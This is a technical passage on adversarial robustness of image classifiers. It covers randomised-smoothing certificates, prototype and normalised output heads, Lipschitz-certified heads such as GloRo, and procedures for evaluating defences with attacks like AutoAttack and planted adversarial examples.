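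Randomised smoothing turns the size of the majority into a guarantee. Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the first such guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one possible from the vote shares alone. Take any classifier *f*, called the base classifier, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* gives most often over all possible noise. If that class has probability *p*_A and the runner-up has probability *p*_B, no change with an l2 length below

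*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can alter the answer of *g*. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − *p*_A, and using this upper limit gives the simpler formula *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A).

For σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, which is more than the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10. If the runner-up's probability is known to be only 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73.

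The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. Suppose *f* answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph, and an attacker shifts the photograph by δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ too. The worst classifier gives as few "cat" answers as possible in the new cloud while keeping 90% in the old one. It does this by answering "cat" at the points with the lowest ratio of likelihood in the new cloud to likelihood in the old. This ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. The worst classifier therefore answers "cat" behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ and something else beyond it.

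In that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. For 90% of the old cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be 1.28σ = 0.64 from the photograph. A shift of length *s* towards it leaves a cat probability of

Φ(1.28 − *s*/σ)

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and converts standard deviations back into a probability. For a shift of 0.5 this is 61%, so "cat" still wins. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. Every other classifier with the same 90% vote does at least as well.

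A linear classifier is therefore the worst case. If a two-class classifier is linear from pixels to decision, smoothing it with exact probabilities does not change any of its answers, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing helps a deep network because many of its errors lie in small regions near the picture, where the noise rarely lands.

### Where the guarantee comes from

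The result also follows from the earlier rule that the tolerance in pixels is at least *r*/*L*. For any *f*, each class's Φ⁻¹(*p*) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, so σ = 0.5 gives *L* = 2. The cat score is 1.28 above the point where the vote is even, so the guarantee is 1.28/2 = 0.64. In an ordinary network, *L* depends on what the network has learned and is hard to bound usefully, but with smoothing the amount of noise sets a known limit on *L*.

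Paranjape and colleagues, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan, instead inferred robustness from the failure of particular attacks, which may miss existing adversarial examples. Their vote and distance rules do not limit how quickly the scores can change as the pixels change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also add noise in their network, but they give no theorem linking the strength of the noise and the share of the votes to a distance.

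Thresholding could provide a guarantee for some images without voting. Under an l∞ budget of 0.3, only pixels with values from 52 to 203 can cross the threshold. If a digit has no such pixels, the thresholded image and the prediction stay the same. If it has ten, checking at most 1,024 thresholded images shows whether an attack within the budget can change the prediction. The number of images doubles with each additional pixel in this range, so the check soon becomes impractical, but Paranjape and colleagues could have reported it for the digits with the fewest such pixels.

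Cohen and colleagues' theorem also applies to both earlier designs, because it allows *f* to be any classifier, even a random one. An evaluator could add Gaussian noise to either network's inputs, count how often it predicts each class and obtain a certified radius. The radius would be useful only if the network stayed accurate under that noise.

### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute the vote of a deep network over all possible noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. If the network classifies 90,000 of those copies as "cat", the bound is slightly below 0.9 and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. With 900 out of 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.56. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large, so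 the guarantee is probabilistic, unlike the one for nearest-prototype classifiers.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, so the full validation set of 50,000 pictures would take about two months. Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can force such a refusal by changing a picture within the certified radius so that the vote is nearly even.

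The classifiers correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise. Accuracy without an attack was 67% at a noise level σ of 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

These radii are small compared with the changes that l∞ attacks allow. An l2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, moves each value by about a third of one step out of 255. The usual l∞ budget of 4/255 allows an l2 change of up to about 6. On CIFAR-10, covering the full l∞ budget of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. To reach that radius with σ = 0.5, at least 99.97% of noisy copies would have to receive the same label.

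The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical l2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. A network trained only on clean pictures usually fails on such inputs, so designers train the base classifier on noisy pictures or put a denoiser in front of it, which may be a diffusion model, as in DiffPure. The guarantee comes from counting the votes under known noise, so it holds even if the denoiser is easy to fool.

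### Recent certified results

Better denoisers and training have improved the results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful errors. This certified 92.0% of MNIST images at an l2 radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method. Voráček and Hein's prototypes certified 73.0% at the larger radius of 1.58, with a guarantee that does not depend on sampling.

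*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested several diffusion denoisers on 250 ImageNet images. Using five votes instead of one within the denoising step lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy. On easy images, the extra votes strengthen an already correct majority, which increases the certified radius.

No single noise level σ suits every picture. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, so σ = 0.25 can never certify a radius of 1. A larger σ can, but it makes some pictures unrecognisable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second smoothed network to set σ for each picture. The method certifies one radius within which σ stays the same and another within which the classifier's label stays the same, and the smaller of the two is the final guarantee. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy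 at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The extra network adds about 60% to the computation at prediction time.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of the sampling. They treat the feature extractor as linear around the picture, calculate how the noise would spread the logits, and sample from an approximate distribution of class probabilities. This reduces the computation needed for certification by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without training on noisy pictures.

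Lin and colleagues say that the formal guarantee survives, but their linear approximation assumes small noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise in a CIFAR-10 picture has an l2 length of about 14. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the error of the approximation itself. The higher certified accuracy is also a reason for caution, because ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples already measures the true vote almost exactly. If both methods use the same network, noise and radius formula, a much larger radius must come from overestimating the vote, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a radius.

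## New output layers on features already made robust

Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining experiments suggest that a better output layer helps little while the extractor amplifies small changes. A better output layer could help once the extractor is stable. Researchers have tested this with extractors trained under a Lipschitz penalty and with adversarially trained extractors. They have also designed output layers for networks whose Lipschitz constant has a proven limit.

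### Three heads on the same frozen features

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with and without a penalty on amplification. They then froze each network's feature extractor and compared three output heads on it.

The penalty compares each training image *x* with a copy *x*′ that has random noise added. If *h* and *h*′ are their feature vectors, it adds

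max(0, ‖*h* − *h*′‖² − *L*²‖*x* − *x*′‖²)

to the training loss. With the chosen target of *L* = 0.032, the penalty is zero if the features move at most 0.032 times as far as the pixels. It needs one extra pass through the extractor per batch, whereas adversarial training needs several passes in both directions.

The first head was the linear head trained with the extractor. The second was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide margin. The third was generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ), which assigns the class of the nearest prototype and is trained with the same distance-gap loss that Saralajew and colleagues used. Each class had one prototype, which was passed through the frozen extractor but stored as an image, so a person can look at it.

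With one prototype per class, the nearest-prototype rule is linear, as the algebra for Wang's distance head showed. All three heads therefore have flat boundaries between classes and differ only in where they place them. Every linear head has an exact margin, given by the distance formula for the cat example. This contradicts Khan and colleagues, who explain their results by saying that the prototype head has a built-in margin and a linear head with softmax has none.

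The combination of prototypes and penalised features did best on MNIST. Under PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.20, it kept about 53% accuracy, while all three heads on ordinary features fell to nearly zero. The penalty raised the average l2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head, and from 0.91 to 1.79 for both the linear head and the SVM. Both the penalty and the choice of head seemed to matter for robustness. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98%.

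On CIFAR-10, fooling the prototype head took an average change of 0.194, with or without the penalty. Carlini and Wagner had needed 0.17 to push an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into its easiest wrong class, so neither extractor was robust by this measure. The penalty helped the prototype head under PGD, but the paper is inconsistent about the other two heads. The penalty clearly helped them at small budgets according to the results section, but not at all according to the discussion.

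The ranking was different again on Imagenette. The SVM on penalised features did best under PGD, followed by the prototype head, which led under FGSM at larger budgets. The penalty raised the prototype head's Carlini-Wagner distance from 0.387 to 0.414. This gain is small compared with the change in the ordinary linear network's distance, from 0.36 to 0.46, between two runs of the experiment.

### Which loss the attacker should follow

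Freezing the features rules out one explanation for the prototype head's advantage, but the attacks still differed between heads. Khan and colleagues attacked the linear head and the SVM using the cross-entropy loss, and the prototype head using its own loss, (*d*⁺ − *d*⁻)/(*d*⁺ + *d*⁻).

Suppose an image's features lie at a distance of 1 from the correct prototype and 9 from the nearest wrong one. The gradient of the prototype loss gives nine times as much weight to moving away from the correct prototype as to moving towards the wrong one. But the boundary is flat, so the shortest way across it is parallel to the line from the correct prototype to the wrong one. Moving away from the correct prototype in any other direction wastes part of the attack's budget. An attack on the difference between the squared distances would follow the shortest direction exactly and treat all three heads alike.

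Khan and colleagues found a worse mistake in their own preliminary experiments. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximized, which made the network look much more robust than it was. The penalty does not affect the trained classifier's decision, so the attack can use up its allowed perturbation stretching the features without changing the label. They removed the penalty from the attack and warn other researchers about the error.

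The remaining attacks were fairly light. PGD ran for 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets, from one random starting point, and the evaluation did not include AutoAttack. The choice of attack made a large difference on MNIST, where the best model's accuracy at a budget of 0.20 was about 81% under FGSM and 53% under PGD.

### How stable the features really were

The penalty discourages amplification but does not guarantee a limit on it. Khan and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and counted how often a noisy copy's features moved further than the target allowed. They used a weight of 10 in the main experiments.

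| Data | Weight of the penalty | Pairs over the limit | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 86.7% | 98.47% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25.2% | 98.32% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4.1% | 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 75.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40.1% | 67.00% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3% | 76.36% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55.1% | 66.49% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13.1% | 30.69% |

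On CIFAR-10, the average stretch over these pairs was 0.081, about two and a half times the target of 0.032. The stretch in the worst direction must be much larger. The extractor has only 64 outputs, so if it is roughly linear near an image, it responds to changes in at most 64 independent directions of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. Most of a random change falls outside those directions, while an attacker can use the most sensitive one. The largest stretch is then at least √(3,072/64), or about 7 times the typical random stretch, and could be up to 55 times as large. This puts the local Lipschitz constant between about 0.6 and 4.5.

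Dividing the head's tolerance by 0.032 would therefore give a false guarantee. Khan and colleagues say that their results are empirical. The target also has limited meaning, because a network can satisfy the penalty by shrinking all its features while the head's weights grow to compensate, which changes no decision. Khan and colleagues found that a target of zero produced almost the same training curves as 0.032, so the penalty seems to generally discourage the network from responding to noise.

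### A hybrid head on adversarially trained networks

Wang tested a new head on much stronger extractors, taken from adversarially trained networks on the public leaderboard. He froze the extractors and trained the head on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this took a single pass through the training images.

The plain distance head did not work everywhere, so Wang designed a hybrid of the linear head and the distance head. It keeps a long-term average *c*ₖ of the features of each class *k*. It also runs the original linear head on every image in the current batch and averages the features of the images assigned to each class, which gives a second average *m*ₖ. The prototype for class *k* is

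*Ac*ₖ + *Bm*ₖ + *v*

where training adjusts the matrices *A* and *B* and the vector *v*. The head picks the class with the nearest prototype. The idea is that *m*ₖ adds the linear head's finer distinctions between classes, while *c*ₖ keeps the prototypes stable.

The prototypes therefore depend on which other images are in the batch, so the same image can get different labels in different batches. Someone who controls the other images might also be able to influence its label.

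On ImageNet, Wang trained with batches of 64 images. With a thousand equally common classes, there is only about a 6% chance that the linear head assigns any of the other 63 images to the same class as a given image. So *m*ₖ for the chosen class is usually the image's own feature vector, and for the great majority of other classes it is zero. The hybrid head treats the linear head's choice differently from every other class, and an attack on the image moves that prototype along with the features.

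The table gives Wang's results for two networks, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For the last four rows, he removed or replaced parts of the hybrid head.

| Network and head | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Bartoldson and colleagues), original linear head | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, hybrid head | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet, original linear head | 78.5% | 58.3% |
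| ImageNet, hybrid head | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet, hybrid without long-term averages | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, hybrid without learned mixing | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet, plain l2 distance head | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet, hybrid with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

The plain distance head was 3.2 points less robust than the original linear head, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that distances are inherently more robust. Removing either the long-term averages or the learned mixing eliminated almost all of the hybrid's advantage. With 5,000 test images, differences of half a point are too small to interpret.

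### Whether the hybrid's gain is real

The linear head assigns each image to a single class, so the prototypes can jump when that assignment changes. Wang recognised that this would obstruct gradient attacks. An earlier version that used only the batch averages had seemed robust, but adversarial examples made for the linear head fooled it.

He therefore attacked two stand-ins for the hybrid and tested the resulting images on the hybrid itself. One stand-in was the original linear head, and the other was a smooth version of the hybrid in which each image contributes to every class in proportion to its softmax probability. He also ran Square Attack directly on the hybrid.

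This is a sensible start, but the original networks faced a more direct test. APGD could follow their exact gradients, while the gradient attacks on the hybrid had to transfer from a stand-in. If some adversarial examples failed to transfer, a gain of about two points could disappear under a direct attack. Such an attack could choose a wrong class, fix the batch averages as if the linear head had already assigned the image to that class, and move the features towards the resulting prototype. Fixing the assignment removes the discontinuities, so the gradient is exact. At the end, the attack would have to check that the linear head does assign the image to the chosen class.

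Wang defines the result as the minimum accuracy across the attacks. If he means the lowest of the accuracies measured separately for each attack, the result can overstate robustness. For example, if two attacks each fool a different 20% of the images, the minimum accuracy is 80%, but only 60% of the images resist both.

To save computation, Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100, and no FAB attack. He estimates that these changes raised all the accuracies by about half a percentage point. Because the changes affected both heads, they matter less for the comparison than the fact that he attacked the two heads differently.

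The extra training could also explain part of the gain. The original networks received none, and Wang does not report results for an ordinary linear head trained further with the same adversarial examples and loss. The version with inner products can't serve as that control because it keeps the hybrid's mixed prototypes. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid gained 2.3 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy, but further adversarial training of a linear head might have produced similar changes.

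The largest gain, from 58.0% to 63.6%, was on an older CIFAR-10 network, which might have benefited from the newer training loss. But a network by Cui and colleagues, who developed that loss, also improved, from 67.7% to 69.8%. So the newer loss is unlikely to explain every gain, although a few more training steps still might. These are Wang's own measurements, so the 76.4% is best treated as an upper bound, not a new record.

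### Normalising the features and the weights

Adversarial training can also include a new head from the start. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) removes the constant terms from the linear head and scales the feature vector and each row of weights to length 1. Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and its row of weights.

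In the cat example, the features (2, 1) point in the same direction as the cat weights (1, 0.5), so the cat logit is 1. The dog logit is 0.8 and the truck logit is −0.89. During training, the method subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the correct class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by 15. "Cat" and "dog" then both score 12, and the loss is 0.69 even though the features align perfectly with the cat weights. To reduce the loss, training has to increase the angle between the cat and dog weights. Lengthening the features or the weights does not change the loss.

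As with Chou and Chen's learned codewords, comparing angles leaves the decision rule linear, so any benefit has to come from training. Pang and colleagues argue that normalisation makes the training attacks more efficient, because an attack on ordinary logits may be partly wasted on changing the length of the features. In one of their tests, two steps of PGD reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 50.37% when the attack used the ordinary logits and to 33.75% when it used normalised features.

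They also argue that normalisation focuses training on difficult images. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so images the classifier has learned well soon have little influence. Normalising the weights also stops the weights of frequently attacked classes from growing ever longer.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, the method appeared to raise accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 53.97% to 59.36%. Normalising only the features gave 54.46% and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, so nearly all the gain required both. But this attack used the cosines without the factor of 15. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the softmax then separates likely wrong classes only weakly from unlikely ones. In the cat example, "dog" gets only about 5 times the probability of "truck", and the attack weights the two classes in the same proportion. With the factor of 15, the ratio is about 10¹¹, so the attack concentrates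 on "dog".

Pang and colleagues tested this by attacking the scaled training loss, which lowered accuracy from 59.36% to 55.25%. With 500 attack steps, accuracy fell to 52.54%, compared with 51.63% for ordinary adversarial training under the same number of steps, so the gain shrank from over five points to about one.

They also combined the method with adversarial logit pairing and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and altered images. The table compares the lowest accuracy they report for each network under any of these attacks.

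| Training method | Clean, ordinary head | Clean, normalised head | Lowest under attack, ordinary head | Lowest under attack, normalised head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.75% | 86.19% | 51.23% | 52.54% |
| Logit pairing | 87.18% | 89.91% | 49.55% | 48.64% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 84.88% | 53.58% | 53.50% |

By this stricter comparison, the normalised head improved robustness in only one of the three cases, though it raised clean accuracy when combined with logit pairing. On ImageNet, the head raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 32.13% to 40.22%, but a scaled attack might shrink that gain too. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, agreed with the other reviewers that most of the improvements were minor but praised their consistency.

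*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* by Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) includes an independent test of the normalised head on a ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, the head scored 47.29% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.20% for ordinary adversarial training, and 25.73% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.98%. Its clean accuracy was lower on both datasets. These results suggest that the method has almost no effect on robustness, at least for this architecture and the original settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two training penalties based on the angles.

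### Prototypes that double as weights

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues developed Adv-DPNP, a method in which each class has a single vector that serves as both its prototype and its row of weights. These vectors all have the same length, so the prototype nearest to an input's features also has the largest inner product with them, and the classification rule is again linear.

The training loss pulls each image's features towards the correct prototype and pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. It also penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its adversarial version. The extractor is trained on both kinds of image, but only clean images update the prototypes, so that attacks during training cannot shift them.

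The method spreads the prototypes almost as far apart as possible. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between a prototype and its nearest neighbour was 95.3°, compared with 73.9° for the weights of an ordinary adversarially trained network. The largest angle by which ten vectors can all be separated is 96.4°, which is how Max-Mahalanobis centres are arranged. Features of the same class also clustered more tightly. Under attack, their spread within classes, relative to the distance between classes, was about half that of the ordinary network.

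Robustness improved much less than the geometry. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-18 at an l∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
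| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Adv-DPNP offers a slightly better balance between clean and robust accuracy. But even with nearly ideal spacing between the classes, it gained only one point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on CIFAR-100, so the spacing of the class weights evidently did not limit the ordinary network. Adv-DPNP also trains on clean images and rewards consistent predictions, so the small gain may not come from the head.

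The evaluation was better than most. AutoAttack gives a fair comparison here because the finished classifier is an ordinary differentiable network, and PGD reduced accuracy to 0% when the budget was large enough. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also used the full training loss as the attack objective, which lowered accuracy under PGD only from 53.68% to 53.39%. This check is weaker evidence than AutoAttack because a training loss can contain terms unrelated to the classifier's decision, as Khan and colleagues found with their penalty.

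### Linear heads with a proven margin

Certified Lipschitz networks have a proven upper limit on how much the feature extractor can stretch the distance between inputs. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives one such limit. It holds for every possible input change, which a penalty on random pairs cannot ensure. The head is then designed to turn this limit into the largest possible robustness guarantee.

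For a linear head, the distance to the boundary is exact in feature space, so the guarantee in pixels is

(*z*ₐ − *z*_b) / (*L*‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖)

for the closest rival *b*. If *L* = 1, the cat photograph has a guarantee of 0.71. Calculating the guarantee for each pair of classes is worth the effort. A cruder method uses one limit for the whole weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch any feature vector. For the cat example this factor is 1.69, and the guarantee falls to 0.5/(√2 × 1.69), or 0.21.

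Last-layer normalisation builds on the pairwise formula. It scales each row of the head's weights to length 1 but does not limit the matrix as a whole. The network cannot widen the gaps between logits by lengthening the rows, so it has to separate the features. The method also allows more classes than features, unlike a rule that forces the rows to be perpendicular.

GloRo, short for "globally robust", adds an extra class that means "not certified". If *a* is the leading class and ε the l2 budget, the extra class's logit is

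*z*⊥ = max over *b* ≠ *a* of (*z*_b + ε*L*‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖)

This gives every rival the largest gain on the leading class that an attacker could achieve. If the leading class still wins, no change within the budget can alter the answer. With *L* = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the extra logit for the cat photograph is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 2.35. The cat logit is 2.5, so the network certifies the answer. With a budget of 1, the extra logit is 2.71, which exceeds the cat logit, so the network does not certify the answer.

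Training includes the extra class in the cross-entropy loss. At a budget of 1, this raises the loss for the photograph from 0.49 to 1.05. Multiplying the weights and constants by 100 also multiplies the attacker's possible gain by 100, and the loss rises to 20.7. The same scaling would make an ordinary softmax loss almost vanish, as in defensive distillation. The network can certify the photograph at this budget only by widening the gap relative to *L*‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖, either by moving the features further from the boundary or by amplifying pixel changes less.

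## How these defences are tested

GloRo's certificate holds whatever the attacker tries. Most defences that alter the first or last layer have no such proof, so their measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack used to test them. Verma and Swami's output code, for example, scored 57% under its designers' attack and less than 5% under a stronger one.

### The tests in order

Advice on testing defences comes from Athalye and colleagues, from Tramèr and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and from Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For a defence that changes the input or output layer, their advice amounts to roughly seven steps.

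1. State the budget. The evaluator fixes the norm, the size of the change and the attacker's knowledge before running anything. For a randomised defence this includes the number of tries, and for one that can refuse, whether a refusal counts as an error. Attacks that minimise the l2 length should look weak under an l∞ budget. If they come within a few points of the l∞ attacks, as they did in the original tests of k-winners-take-all, the l∞ attacks are probably not working properly.

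2. Attack the logits instead of the probabilities. The DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits, divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and puts a minus sign in front. For the cat photograph this gives −(2.5 − 2.0)/(2.5 + 1.5) = −0.125. A simple check is to divide the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 and repeat an attack on the cross-entropy loss. No decision changes, so if accuracy under attack drops, the softmax was saturated.

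3. Replace blocked steps. The attack should include the input layer, with BPDA for any part that has no useful derivative, and leave out output functions that only preserve the order of the logits. A loss that jumps about from step to step suggests that each gradient is valid only in a tiny region. Tramèr and colleagues saw this with k-winners-take-all and averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around each image. Accuracy fell to 0.16% for an adversarially trained version, whose designers had claimed 50.0%.

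4. Average over randomness. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step, and the evaluator should raise the number until accuracy stops falling. It also helps to classify unaltered images several times. One generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied got the same clean image wrong on 5% to 10% of tries, so an attacker could simply resubmit it.

5. Attack the original linear head and transfer the result, as Wang did with his hybrid head. If the transferred examples fool the new head more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is faulty. The opposite result means little. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Transfer works best when the stand-in is nearly identical to the target, which favours a stand-in that shares the target's extractor.

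6. Run a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, or one that needs only the label if the defence distorts the scores. If it does better than the gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading.

7. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy above chance at an l∞ budget of 0.5, which allows a uniformly grey picture, means that the attack has failed. A curve that does reach zero is weaker evidence, because even a poor attack succeeds once the budget is large enough.

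Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, instead of reporting accuracy under the single most successful attack. In one of Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy was 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under all four parts of AutoAttack together.

Their results for the separate parts show some of the odd patterns. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Pang and colleagues' fixed class centres, k-winners-take-all, and a defence by Chan and colleagues.

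| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Fixed class centres | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

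The results in the first row look normal, because the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and Square Attack is weaker. With the fixed centres, the cross-entropy attack hardly works but the DLR attack always does, which points to the softmax as the cause. Square Attack does best on k-winners-take-all, so the problem there must be in the gradients. The last row shows a limit of the sixth step. Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy on a network with almost no robustness, so its failure alone is no evidence that a defence works.

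### Heads that the attacker trains

If a designer trained the extractor and the new head together, there is no original linear head to attack, but the evaluator can fit one to the frozen features. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu do this for each block of layers in the network. They average the block's features over the image and train a linear layer to predict the class from them.

Their attack then divides the logits of one such head and those of the network itself by the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and combines the two sets. The cat photograph's logits become 5, 4 and −3. The lead is always 1 after this step, so the softmax cannot saturate. The attack tries several weightings of the two heads and ignores the added head once that head misclassifies the example. An example counts as a success only if the original network misclassifies it.

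On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy only slightly below AutoAttack's results for networks that owed their robustness to adversarial training. TRADES fell from 53.08% under AutoAttack to 52.94%, and Pang and colleagues' hypersphere embedding, with a reported accuracy of 62.14%, fell from 53.74% to 53.64%. The drop was larger for some defences whose accuracy AutoAttack had already cut sharply. One with a reported accuracy of 78.68% fell from 13.42% to 11.09%, and another, reported at 77.68%, fell from 1.35% to 0.21%.

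Yu and colleagues conclude that the features inside "robust" networks are themselves vulnerable. But a successful attack through a layer shows that the layer supplies a useful gradient, not that it is the source of the weakness. They also adversarially trained a network with the extra heads attached. Its accuracy under their attack was 41.26%, compared with 41.05% for a network trained without the heads. That difference is too small to show that protecting intermediate features helps, though clean accuracy was about four points higher.

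### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, the network may be robust or the attack may be weak. To distinguish these cases, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, run the attack on a modified network that is certain to have an adversarial example for every image tested. They keep the network's feature extractor and replace only its head.

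1. Take a clean image and draw 999 random images from inside the budget around it. Draw one more from a corner, where every pixel value changes by the full ε. This is the planted example.
2. Pass all of them, and the clean image, through the frozen extractor.
3. Train a linear head with two classes, one for the planted example and one for all the other images. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
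4. Rescale the head's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones, and move its boundary very close to the planted example.
5. Run the designers' original attack from the clean image. The planted example lies within the budget and has a different label, so a sound attack should find it or another like it.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They also try about 400 random changes to each image. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

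A simplified case shows why random search should fail where a gradient succeeds. Suppose the extractor passes the pixels on unchanged and the head scores a change by its inner product with the planted one. On a CIFAR-10 image, the planted change scores 3,072 in units of ε². Random corners score zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 55, so random search has no realistic chance of finding the planted corner, while a single FGSM step reaches it exactly.

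The test gets harder as the boundary moves closer to the planted example. For a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, moving it closer made two attacks succeed less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. FAB was also the strongest of the three against the original network, reducing its accuracy to 0.71%, compared with 32.32% and 8.16% for the other two. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search also starts to work before that point, the attack has failed the test.

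They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Nobody had previously broken two of these. For one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let the network's normalisation statistics keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

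The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack moved each image away from the label the network had predicted, even if that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this fault because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Conversely, four improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

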